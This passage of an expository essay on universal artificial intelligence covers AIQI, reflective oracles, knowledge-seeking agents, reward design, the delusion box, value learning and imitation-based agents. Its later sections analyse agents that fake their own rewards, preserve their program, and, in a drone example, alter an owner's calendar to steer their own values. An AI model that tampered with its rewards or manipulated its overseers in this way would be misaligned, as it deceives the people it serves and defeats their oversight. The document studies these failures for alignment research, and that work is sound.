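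The last step of the proof shows that small one-step gaps keep the total shortfall small. This needs proof because a policy with small one-step gaps in familiar situations could still be far from optimal if improving it took several changes at once. Along a certain course of action, the total shortfall now is at most the one-step gap plus γ times the expected total shortfall one step later. With γ = 0.9, applying this inequality 39 times leaves a remainder of 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. The one-step gaps add at most 0.006/(1 − 0.9) = 0.06. At late enough times, the forecasting errors add at most 0.02, so the total shortfall is below 0.1.

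Kim and Lee use this argument to repair the result for Self-AIXI, where it replaces the assumption that Catt and colleagues needed. If Self-AIXI also takes random actions at a small rate, and its mixtures include the true environment and its own policy, it comes within ε of the optimum. In the island example, the random actions sometimes make the agent jump into the water, so it learns that it can swim.

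The proof establishes only what happens in the limit and gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. With two actions and the parameters above, its argument applies only once the forecasts of the future are within about 10⁻¹²⁹ of the truth, because the probability of a particular sequence of 39 actions could be as low as 0.0005³⁹. A better proof might require far less accuracy.

### The grain of truth problem

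The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its returns. This condition looks circular, because that distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on its predictions, which depend on the hypotheses. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it predicts only an environment that does not include AIXI.

The obvious choice of hypotheses, all computable return-predictors, may not work. A mixture over all of them is not computable, so AIQI's behaviour may not be either. Its true returns could then follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes.

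Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the same problem in game theory in 1993. For each player to learn to predict the others and respond as well as possible, each player's hypotheses must include the others' strategies, which are themselves responses to predictions. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any round but both do better if both cooperate. Consider strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any belief about such opponents is another strategy of this kind, so the class is consistent. The class is no longer consistent if it also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best response may then lie outside the class.

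Leike and colleagues found a much larger consistent class by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can ask it whether some program T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. T may consult the same oracle, even about T itself.

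This does not lead to a contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. Suppose that T asks the oracle whether T will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, T would always output 0, and if it always answered no, T would always output 1, so the answer would be wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, T outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the random answer is allowed.

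A program can also use the oracle to measure probabilities. It tests whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide. If T sometimes runs forever without output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs, which turns every semimeasure into a probability distribution.

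Kim and Lee define AIQI's hypotheses as all the return-predictors that a program with access to the oracle can compute to any desired precision. Such a program can also compute AIQI's mixture and choose its actions, so if the environment is in the corresponding class, the true return-predictor is among AIQI's hypotheses. AIQI has to break ties at random because the oracle cannot always distinguish equal estimates from very close ones.

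In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that the corresponding class of environments includes every computable one. They also fill the second gap in the 2023 proof by constructing a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI. They did not try to justify the condition on off-policy behaviour, and noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes.

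A reflective oracle answers questions about arbitrary programs, but it cannot decide in general whether a program halts, because its random answers give too little information. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can approximate its answers ever more closely but can never determine how close the approximation is. An AIQI that uses this oracle is also limit-computable.

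The same construction also works for several AIQI agents in one environment. Each treats the others as part of its surroundings, and eventually no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy (an ε-Nash equilibrium). However, all the agents must share one oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate agents but more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself.

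### Learning from another policy's data

AIQI's guarantee holds only on-policy, that is, when AIQI itself has produced the history. AIXI's self-optimizing theorem also covers histories that another policy produced, provided that some policy could do well after them. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI has no such guarantee. A version of their counterexample uses episodes of three steps and two actions, A and B. The agent receives a reward only at the end of each episode:

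- 1 if it played AAA
- 0 if it started with A but played B later
- 0.2 if it started with B.

Suppose AIQI learns from the data of a careless player who starts with A half the time but then completes AAA only one time in ten.

| First action | Average reward in the data | Reward with the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

AIQI correctly learns that starting with A earned 0.1 on average and that starting with B earned 0.2. It therefore starts with B and earns 0.8 less than it could in every episode. Its forecasts are accurate, but they describe what happens if the careless player continues the episode.

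The problem disappears if AIQI generates its own data. Random exploration sometimes takes it to AA, where it learns that another A yields 1 and B yields 0, so it begins to choose A after AA. The average return after a single A then rises, and AIQI begins to choose A at the second step too. Soon starting with A yields close to 1, and AIQI prefers it to B.

An agent with a model of percepts could learn from the careless player's data that AAA earns 1, and then plan to choose it every time. AAA appears in one episode out of 20, which is enough to learn its return. A percept model can be combined with any policy, whereas a forecast of returns applies only to the policy that produced those returns.

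Percept models have limits of their own, though. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies agents that plan with a learned approximation of a Bayesian mixture. Training gives the model no reason to be right about actions that the data never contain, and a planner may seek out those actions because the model is too optimistic about them. Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by

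δ(c) + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2)

where η is the model's excess prediction error on its training data, in bits per episode, and δ(c) is the probability that the policy enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the data do. A policy of always playing A reaches the end of AAA 20 times as often as the careless player, so c = 20 makes δ(c) zero. With η = 0.001, the error is at most 0.083, which is small enough for the planner to prefer AAA to a reward of 0.2. If the careless player had never completed AAA, the bound would give no useful guarantee.

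### Experiments with a computable version

Kim and Lee also tested AIQI-CTW, a version that ordinary computers can run. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting, a fast method that averages over many models that each predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that predicts percepts with the same method and chooses actions by simulating possible futures.

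The three tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and a 4×4 grid in which the agent looks for a goal. Over eight runs per task, AIQI-CTW did better on all three for a given amount of computing time. It chooses each action much faster because it does no simulation.

In this comparison AIQI was faster, but it did not necessarily learn more from each step. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulations in the grid task to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

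The settings were also far from those in the theorem. AIQI-CTW used 9 or 13 return levels, horizons of 2 to 12 steps, and a period equal to the horizon, without the extra steps the proof requires. The experiments suggest that predicting returns can work well in small tasks, but they do not test the optimality result.

### What AIQI has to know about the world

Suppose each lever gives a fixed reward and a light beside the levers flashes in a complicated pattern. AIXI predicts both the rewards and the light, but AIQI can ignore the light because it doesn't affect returns. If the light showed which lever was about to give a reward, AIQI would have to learn what the colours mean, but it would need to predict later colours only as far as they affected its return. In a world where every action always earns 1, the true return-predictor is a very short program, however complex the observations are.

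Rewards can force AIQI to learn more. In the guessing game, a correct guess of the next bit earns a reward of 1. Let p be the probability that the bit is 1. The guess affects only the current reward, so the expected returns of the two guesses differ by (1 − γ)(2p − 1). For p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.04. Once AIQI's return forecasts have converged, anyone who can read them can recover p to within 0.01, although AIQI never computes this probability.

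AIQI is called "model-free" because of how it uses its predictions, but its hypotheses may still contain models. Some return-predictors simulate an environment and an agent step by step and add up the rewards. The simplest way to show that the class contains the true return-predictor is to describe such a program. In a complicated environment, the hypothesis that gains the most weight might be a simulation of this kind. The theorem doesn't require this, and AIQI doesn't extract percept forecasts from the simulation or plan with them.

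This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an observer recovers a world model by giving the agent a series of goals. AIQI has one fixed reward and one set of action probabilities for each history, so the observer cannot change the goal.

An environment could try to give AIQI many goals by displaying a new one from time to time and rewarding the agent for achieving it. AIQI would then have to learn how its actions affect its chances of success, and an observer could recover some of that information from its choices. But the theorem uses long goals without deadlines, while AIQI discounts future rewards. Suppose that achieving a goal gives a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a goal that takes 22 steps adds at most 0.9²², or about 0.098, to the value at the start, so AIQI could ignore the goal and stay within its tolerance of 0.1. Recovering a detailed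 model would require a smaller tolerance or a discount factor closer to 1. Practical agents can also take a middle course with value-equivalent models, which predict only the features of the world that affect returns.

AIQI is thus a counterexample to the claim that an optimal agent must forecast its percepts, at least if "optimal" means coming within ε of the best value in the limit. It still uses universal induction to predict the probabilities of its returns, and those probabilities determine which action it prefers. It can also forecast when rewarded for doing so. If the reward is one minus the squared error of a reported probability, an ε of 0.1 limits the typical error of its reports to about 0.32.

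AIQI does not show that every optimal agent needs a predictor, since a lookup table of its action probabilities would earn exactly as much.

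## Changing the objective while keeping the predictor

AIQI forecasts returns for one particular reward. If a designer changed the reward, AIQI would have to learn its returns again, even if the environment otherwise stayed the same. AIXI forecasts percepts, so a designer could give it a new goal and keep everything it has learned. This seems to make the objective a minor part of a general agent compared with the predictor.

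### Why the objective might matter less

The mixture environment ξ is defined in terms of program lengths and percepts, without reference to a goal. AIXI's rewards are part of its percepts. As Genewein and colleagues point out, its hypotheses cover all computable reward functions as well as all computable dynamics, so finding out what earns reward is also a prediction problem.

A designer can also combine ξ with any goal that depends on the history. A utility function u gives a number to each complete history, and the agent chooses

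aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−length(q))

This is AIXI's formula with u in place of rₜ + … + rₘ, and the percepts no longer need to contain a reward. *AIXIjs* calls these utility agents and describes them as fully autonomous, because they do not depend on an outside reward signal.

Most of what an agent has to learn is about the world, not its goal. An agent that knows how chess pieces move and how its opponent replies could switch from trying to win to trying to lose, and that knowledge would be just as useful.

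Replacing the reward sum affects more of the agent than the formula suggests, even though each premise of the argument above is nearly true. If the argument were entirely right, better prediction would help with every goal, and the goal could be chosen later. The argument assumes unlimited computing power, because an agent with limited capacity would have to choose what to predict.

### An agent that seeks information

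AIXI needs someone to define its rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that does not need this, because its only objective is to explore its world. Orseau places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI".

The 2011 agent seeks histories to which ξ gives a low probability. In a deterministic environment, each program either fits the history or is ruled out, so an improbable history rules out a large share of the hypotheses. This fails in random environments, because a coin toss stays unpredictable however well the agent understands the coin. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said the agent could become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever.

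Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore based the objective on changes in the agent's beliefs. If the history grows from h to h′, the information gain is

IG = Σ w(ν | h′) · log₂( w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) ), over all ν in the class

This is the relative entropy between the new beliefs and the old ones, and the agent maximises its expected value.

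In the two-lever example, the agent learns nothing by pulling L, which always pays 0.6, so the information gain is 0. Pulling R reveals whether it always pays 0 (probability 2/3) or always pays 1 (probability 1/3). If the agent sees a 0, the probability that R always pays 0 rises from 2/3 to 1, a gain of log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. If it sees a 1, the gain is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The expected gain from pulling R is therefore 0.92 bits.

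We now add a lever N that gives no reward and shows the result of a fair coin toss. The table gives the value of one pull under three objectives, for agents with the same beliefs.

| Objective | L | R | N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | L |
| Unpredictability (entropy) of the percept, in bits | 0 | 0.92 | 1 | N |
| Information about the environment, in bits | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | R |

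A longer horizon doesn't help the agent that seeks unpredictable percepts. It loses at least 0.08 bits each time it pulls R instead of N, so it watches coin tosses forever. A reward-maximiser with a discount factor of 0.5 likewise pulls L forever. The information-seeker pulls R at once and learns which environment it is in.

Suppose R yields 1. After 1,000 steps, the first two agents still give this a probability of only 1/3, although each has predicted its own percepts as well as possible. All three agents started with the same predictor, but their objectives determined which data they received and therefore which predictions became accurate. Changing the objective while keeping the predictor thus preserves the prior and the updating rule, but not the beliefs the agent ends up with.

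The general results agree with the example. Hutter's convergence theorem covers only the history that occurs, whereas Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of knowledge-seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal, each by its own objective, in all deterministic computable environments. AIXI has no such guarantee for rewards. Leike explains that knowledge-seekers have an easier task because they needn't balance exploration against exploitation. They also have a reason to avoid inescapable traps, where there would be little left to learn.

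A reward-maximiser can pursue this objective part of the time. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes an agent called Inq, which usually maximises expected reward but sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan of m steps chosen for its expected information gain. The probability that Inq takes the next step of an expedition rises with the information it expects to gain from that expedition, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a ten-step expedition, the limit is 1 in 1,100 at each step, and Inq has to choose the expedition at all ten steps to complete it.

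Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, as long as its planning distance does not keep growing with age. Like AIQI, it acts partly at random, so Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem does not apply to it. A Bayesian agent's forecasts become reliable for any actions its policy might take. Inq's policy might follow any of the most informative expeditions, so its forecasts eventually become reliable for every course of action.

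### Rewards of a single bit

Catt also studies how much detail a reward needs. One scheme replaces a reward of 0.6 with 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which leaves the expected reward unchanged. Catt proves that one-bit rewards can exactly preserve a policy's value if neither the policy nor the environment's responses depend on past rewards. The condition on the environment holds in Markov decision processes, in processes that depend on a fixed number of recent steps, and in partially observable ones.

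The condition on the policy is strong because it excludes any agent that learns from its rewards. Catt concedes that a good policy would naturally depend on rewards but, like most theoretical work, assumes that the policy does not. For a learning agent, one-bit rewards can carry much less information. Suppose a lever always gives a reward of 0.4 or always gives 0.6, and the agent considers both equally likely. One pull reveals which is true, yielding one bit of information. With one-bit rewards, a pull yields only about 0.03 bits.

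In general environments, the loss can be permanent. Catt's counterexample has a first reward of 0, ½ or 1, which determines everything that follows:

- After a first reward of 0, every later reward is 1.
- After a first reward of ½, each later reward is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise.
- After a first reward of 1, each later reward is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise.

The agent's future rewards are therefore worth 1, 2/3 or 1/3 per step. Any fixed rule that turns rewards into bits must give two of the three first rewards the same bit, so no environment with one-bit rewards can assign the right value to all three. Actions have no effect in this example, so losing the correct forecast doesn't make the agent's decisions worse. If the agent could also choose a lever that always pays 0.5, it would need to know whether the alternative was worth 2/3 or 1/3. Copying the original reward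 into the observation would solve the problem, but the agent would still receive more than one bit.

Another scheme sends the reward's binary digits one at a time. An agent that added up the digits would prefer 011 to the larger number 100, because 011 contains two 1s. Catt corrects this by halving the discount weight from each digit to the next, which recovers the original values for policies that respond only to completed rewards.

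The predictor's guarantee still holds, because the environment with one-bit rewards is one of those ξ considers, so ξ dominates it and learns to forecast its percepts. Catt concludes that the choice of reward set does not affect how well a Bayesian agent learns. This is true of forecasting the percepts that remain, but the counterexample shows that those percepts may contain less of what the agent needs to know. A reward is evidence as well as part of the objective, so simplifying the objective may also remove data.

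### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly for the sake of AI alignment. They say AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received, so a utility function that users can specify may be preferable.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. Waiting one more step always increases the utility, but waiting forever yields 0, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which means that events sufficiently far in the future make an arbitrarily small difference to it. Under this condition, they prove that an optimal policy exists.

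Hypotheses that stop producing percepts pose a harder problem. Under the usual definition of value, an agent collects no more rewards after the percepts stop. A general utility function has no such default, and Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret the missing percepts.

If silence means death, the history ends there, and the designer has to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. If it means ignorance, the history continues in a way the hypothesis does not describe, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter examine an agent that assumes the worst continuation, and they calculate its expected utility with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability.

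For non-negative rewards that include 0, both interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. They differ in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment stops producing output with probability ½ before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t).

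| Policy | Value if silence means death | Worst-case value if silence means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If silence means death, an agent that always takes action 2 is still receiving rewards at step t with probability 2^(−t), which gives a total of 2/3. If silence means ignorance, the agent assumes it will receive at least 1, the smallest possible reward, at every step. That contributes 1 to the total, and the chance of receiving 2 instead adds 1/3, for a total of 4/3. The better policy differs between the two columns, even though the forecasts are identical.

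Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage, since an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below. But they admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. A designer who adds a utility function to ξ therefore has to decide how it treats the missing probability, because the predictions don't determine this.

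### The delusion box

An objective also determines what an agent does with accurate forecasts. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a delusion box, a device between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step the agent can program the box to change its percepts before they arrive. They compare four agents that use the same formula and prior and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

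| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | reward | gives itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeker | reaching a goal, defined by observations, as early as possible | shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeker | number of correct predictions | makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | hypotheses ruled out by a distant date | does not use it consistently |

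For the reinforcement learner, let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). A probability above 1/(2 − r̄), which is 0.71 for r̄ = 0.6, is therefore enough for the agent to use the box. The goal-seeker may need far less evidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if it could fake success in 3 steps but would need 10 to achieve the real goal, a probability above 1/128 is enough.

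These agents use the box because they have correctly learned what it does, and a better predictor would discover it sooner. The prediction-seeker shows the danger of making good prediction the objective, since the easiest way for an agent to predict well is to make its observations monotonous. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau gives a similar example of an agent that jumps into a trap because everything it observes there will be the same. The knowledge-seeker avoids such shortcuts because it already knows what it would write into its own percepts. Orseau also tentatively suggests there that seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial objective that an agent cannot fake.

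Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program. In a special case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that never receives reward, the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own program. The learner can always give itself the maximum reward, so only losing its program can reduce its total.

Ring and Orseau call their results statements with arguments rather than theorems with proofs. They also assume that the agent is already confident enough that the box exists. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

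### Agents that learn what to value

One response is to make the utility function itself something to learn. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a design that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on its history. It judges each possible future by the average of these functions, using the probabilities it would assign to them if that future occurred:

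Σ P(h) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h), with the outer sum over future histories and the inner sum over utility functions

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies a similar idea to rewards. Its agent treats an observed reward as evidence about a true utility function, so a chess agent could learn from its rewards which positions are good. The agent gains nothing by tampering with its reward, as long as it does not treat a reading it produced itself as evidence of anything good.

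But the formula has a weakness, because P(U | h) depends on a history the agent helps produce. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can influence its own learning process may choose an action that is certain to be worse by every utility function it considers.

For example, suppose a drone has to deliver a sandwich before it can learn from its owner's calendar whether to take it to work or home, and it considers both equally likely. Flying to work scores 1 by the "work" function and 0.2 by the "home" function, an average of 0.6. The drone could instead stop on the way and change the calendar to "work". It would arrive late and score only 0.9 and 0.1, but it would then be certain that "work" was the right function, so it values this plan at 0.9. The drone therefore changes the calendar, even though this is worse for the owner under both functions.

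### Utilities over the world

Another response is to define utility over what happens in the world, and not over what the agent observes. A utility function over histories can penalise actions that look like tampering, but Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty. Mennen's alternative uses the fact that ξ is a sum over programs. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including events the agent cannot see. The utility function can therefore move inside the sum:

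Σ_q U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−length(q))

If q contains a delusion box, U can depend on what happens behind it, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. Mennen concludes that this removes the danger of tampering.

But U must now assign sensible values under every program, and different programs may describe the world in entirely different terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. AIXI avoids this problem because its goal refers only to percepts, which every hypothesis contains. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy.

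De Blanc repairs the objective by translating the new model's states into states of the old one and applying the original utility function to the result. An algorithm searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's forecasts as closely as possible.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs treated the new middle square as roughly half one old middle square and half the other. It matched each old end square with the corresponding new one, so the goal carried over exactly.

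This case was easy because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so a goal defined by percepts would also have worked. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given full utility to the new second square and about half to the middle one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones.

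*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* also recommends defining utility over the agent's model of the world. It acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause serious failures much simpler than tampering, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a good argument for better prediction, but it doesn't cover cases that no percept can settle.

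Suppose a button turns on a lamp marked "patient recovered". In one program the button also releases a drug that cures the patient, while in another it only lights the lamp. If the agent never sees the patient, both programs produce the same percepts. If the programs are 20 and 23 bits long, their weights stay in a ratio of 8 to 1 however long the agent watches. Which program is right makes no difference to forecasting percepts, but it may be all that matters for U, and the agent's answer will always depend on its prior. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't help, because it limits only errors about percepts.

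### Competence and consequences

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Ben Goertzel (2012) accepts that prediction and reward are important for people and animals, but doubts that they define intelligence far above the human level. He suggests that such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, and that maximising reward may be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. He also quotes Matt Mahoney's comment that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney thinks that none of them, except perhaps evolution, looks like a reinforcement learner, and that none owes its intelligence to prediction.

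Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative. They raise doubts about how widely the theorems apply, but they don't reveal an error in any of them. The general formula requires a system that ranks its possible histories, and humanity as a whole may have no such ranking.

For systems that do have one, part of the original argument still holds. Suppose that, for every policy, ξ and the true environment μ never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of m-step histories. Then for any utility function of those histories with values between 0 and 1, a policy's expected utility under ξ is within ε of its true expected utility. An agent that plans with ξ might overrate its chosen policy by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, so it loses at most 2ε in expected utility, whichever of these utility functions it uses.

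The condition covers every policy, including those the agent never follows. An agent that always pulls L does not meet it, while a knowledge-seeker has a reason to work towards it. The condition also applies only to utilities over histories, so it does not cover goals about the patient behind the lamp. Within these limits, accurate prediction makes an agent competent at any goal. But the bound is the same for u and 1 − u, so an agent that can bring about an outcome almost as reliably as possible can also prevent it almost as reliably as possible, and its predictor does not determine which it will do.

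## Agents that predict actions as well as observations

AIXI's predictor assigns probabilities only to percepts. It takes the agent's actions, which the planner chooses, as inputs. A designer could instead put one universal prior on whole histories, so that each hypothesis is a program that generates both the percepts and the agent's actions. Such a program p gives p(a | h), the probability of the next action a after a history h, and p(e | h a), the probability of the percept e that follows.

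An agent with this prior could act by predicting its next action and taking it, without a planner or an objective. Or it could keep the planner and treat itself as part of the world it predicts. Either way, the designer has to decide whether the agent's own actions count as evidence about which program is right, and existing proposals differ on this.

### An agent that acts by predicting

People learn much of what they know how to do from example. A child learns when to apologise, and a driver learns how to merge, without anyone defining a reward. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes a universal agent based on this idea. The agent starts with a weight for every program in a universal class of history generators. After each percept, it updates these weights as AIXI updates the weights of environments, using only the probability that each program assigned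 to the percept.

To act, the agent averages the programs' forecasts of the next action and draws an action at random from the result:

P(a | h) = Σ_p w(p | h) · p(a | h)

This is the same as picking one program at random, according to the current weights, and taking the action it would take. Rewards are observations like any others, and the agent may ignore them.

The update leaves out p(a | h), the probability that a program gave to the agent's own action. To see why, suppose there are two equally likely generators that agree about everything the world does. One presses button A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and otherwise they press B. The agent therefore presses A with probability 0.5. Suppose it does so. Under Ortega's rule, its belief in the first generator stays at 0.5. If it counted the press as evidence, that belief would rise to

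0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

although the agent has learned nothing. It has only observed its own random choice. It would now press A with probability 0.82, and a second press would raise the belief to 0.99. In the long run it would become certain of one of the generators, and a few early presses would largely decide which.

The mistake can also make the agent's predictions about the world wrong. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and each generator describes somebody who knows where it is and opens that door with probability 0.9. The agent doesn't know where the prize is. If it opens the left door and counts this as evidence, it expects to find the prize there with probability 0.9, when the true chance is 0.5. It would be just as confident if it opened the right door. That confidence would be justified if the agent had watched an informed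 person open the door, but its own choice is not evidence because it was made without knowing where the prize was.

### Learning from revealed answers

The agent's own actions are not evidence, so it can learn how to act only from what it observes. Ortega therefore assumes a protocol that we can picture as a series of questions, each followed by a blank. For each blank, a coin toss decides whether the world or the agent fills it in. The coin's bias may depend on the history the agent has seen, but the toss must not depend on the answer. The agent must also be unable to tell in advance whose turn it is. The standard of success is the answer the world would have supplied for the same blank.

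Let μ be the program that generates the world's part of the record, and suppose that the odds of the agent having to answer never exceed r to 1. Then the relative entropy between the world's answer probabilities and the agent's, added up over all the agent's turns, has an expected total of at most

r · ln(1/w(μ))

With weights of 2^(−K(μ)), this is r · K(μ) ln 2.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the agent's forecasts of everything the world writes, including the revealed answers, have a total expected error of at most ln(1/w(μ)). The agent makes the same forecast whether it or the world fills in the blank, and the coin toss is independent of the answer. Its expected error on its own turns is therefore at most r times its expected error on the world's turns.

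For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe and a fair coin, the total is at most about 693. If every question has a single right answer, the expected number of wrong answers over all time is also at most 693. If the agent has to answer nine questions out of ten, the bound rises to about 6,240. The bound disappears if the world reveals answers more and more rarely, because then no fixed r works.

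Being shown the right action helps an agent far more than being scored on a guess. In the earlier example where one action in a million earns a reward, trial and error can take 999,999 failures. Leaving constants aside, an agent that is shown the right action half of the time should expect at most about 14 failures, because 20 bits are enough to describe the action.

Ortega names two ways that learning from revealed answers can fail to transfer to the agent's own answers. A teacher might choose which answers to reveal based on what they are, for instance by answering only the easy questions. Or the agent might be able to tell when its turn is coming. No observation could then count against a program that predicts all the world's answers correctly but writes 0 on the agent's turns.

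### Reward maximisation as one behaviour among many

The target can be any computable rule that assigns every question either an answer or a probability for each possible answer. Ortega shows that different kinds of question can follow different rules. One kind might describe a small decision problem and its rewards, with the best policy as the answer. Another might set out rules to obey, and a third might describe a conversation that calls for an apology or a refusal. The agent has to learn which rule applies to which questions. Because new questions keep appearing, memorising answers is not enough to keep its total number of mistakes finite.

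On this view, maximising reward is one behaviour that an agent can learn, and it need not define the agent's purpose. The theorem supports this for behaviour that the world can demonstrate. The target behaviour must be computable, so the theorem does not cover teaching the agent to behave like AIXI. Something in the world must also already be able to find the best policies to provide examples of them, whereas AIXI needs only the rewards.

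### When no good example exists

Ortega says that the results guarantee neither high reward nor safety. The agent's behaviour approaches whatever the world would have done in its place. If the better of two levers is pulled in 70 per cent of the world's demonstrations, the agent will come to pull it 70 per cent of the time, whereas a planner with the same reward forecasts would pull it every time.

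Without demonstrations, the agent may never improve. In the example with the buttons, suppose that A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, and that both generators predict this correctly. Percepts then give the agent no evidence for one generator over the other. The agent predicts its rewards perfectly, but it presses each button half of the time and receives an average reward of 0.5 per step forever. Its behaviour depends entirely on which actions its prior associates with good predictions. An agent built almost entirely from a universal predictor can therefore choose badly even when it correctly predicts the consequences of all its actions.

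Ortega recognises the general problem that programs can agree on every observation but recommend different actions, and suggests first teaching an agent basic behaviours and then building on them. Ortega's earlier work with Daniel Braun avoided the problem by pairing each possible environment with its optimal policy, so an agent learns how to act as it learns about the world.

In the two-lever problem, where R is the better lever with probability 1/3, an agent with paired hypotheses pulls R with that probability at each step until it has tried R once, and then keeps to the better lever. The chance of not trying R within ten steps is under 2 per cent. This method, called Thompson sampling, explores even where an AIXI with a short planning distance would pull L forever. But the pairing reintroduces the objective, because somebody has to define which policy is optimal.

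### AIXI stands outside its world

Another reason for an agent to predict its own actions is that real agents are embedded in their environment. A real agent runs on a computer that obeys the same physics as everything else, and anyone nearby can unplug it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI, which is not embedded, to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Percepts can change which action AIXI takes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and none of its hypotheses describes such an event. The usual illustration is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer because it expects to go on choosing afterwards.

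AIXI is also incomputable, so its class of computable hypotheses leaves out agents like itself. If its world contains another AIXI, it may have no accurate hypothesis about that world.

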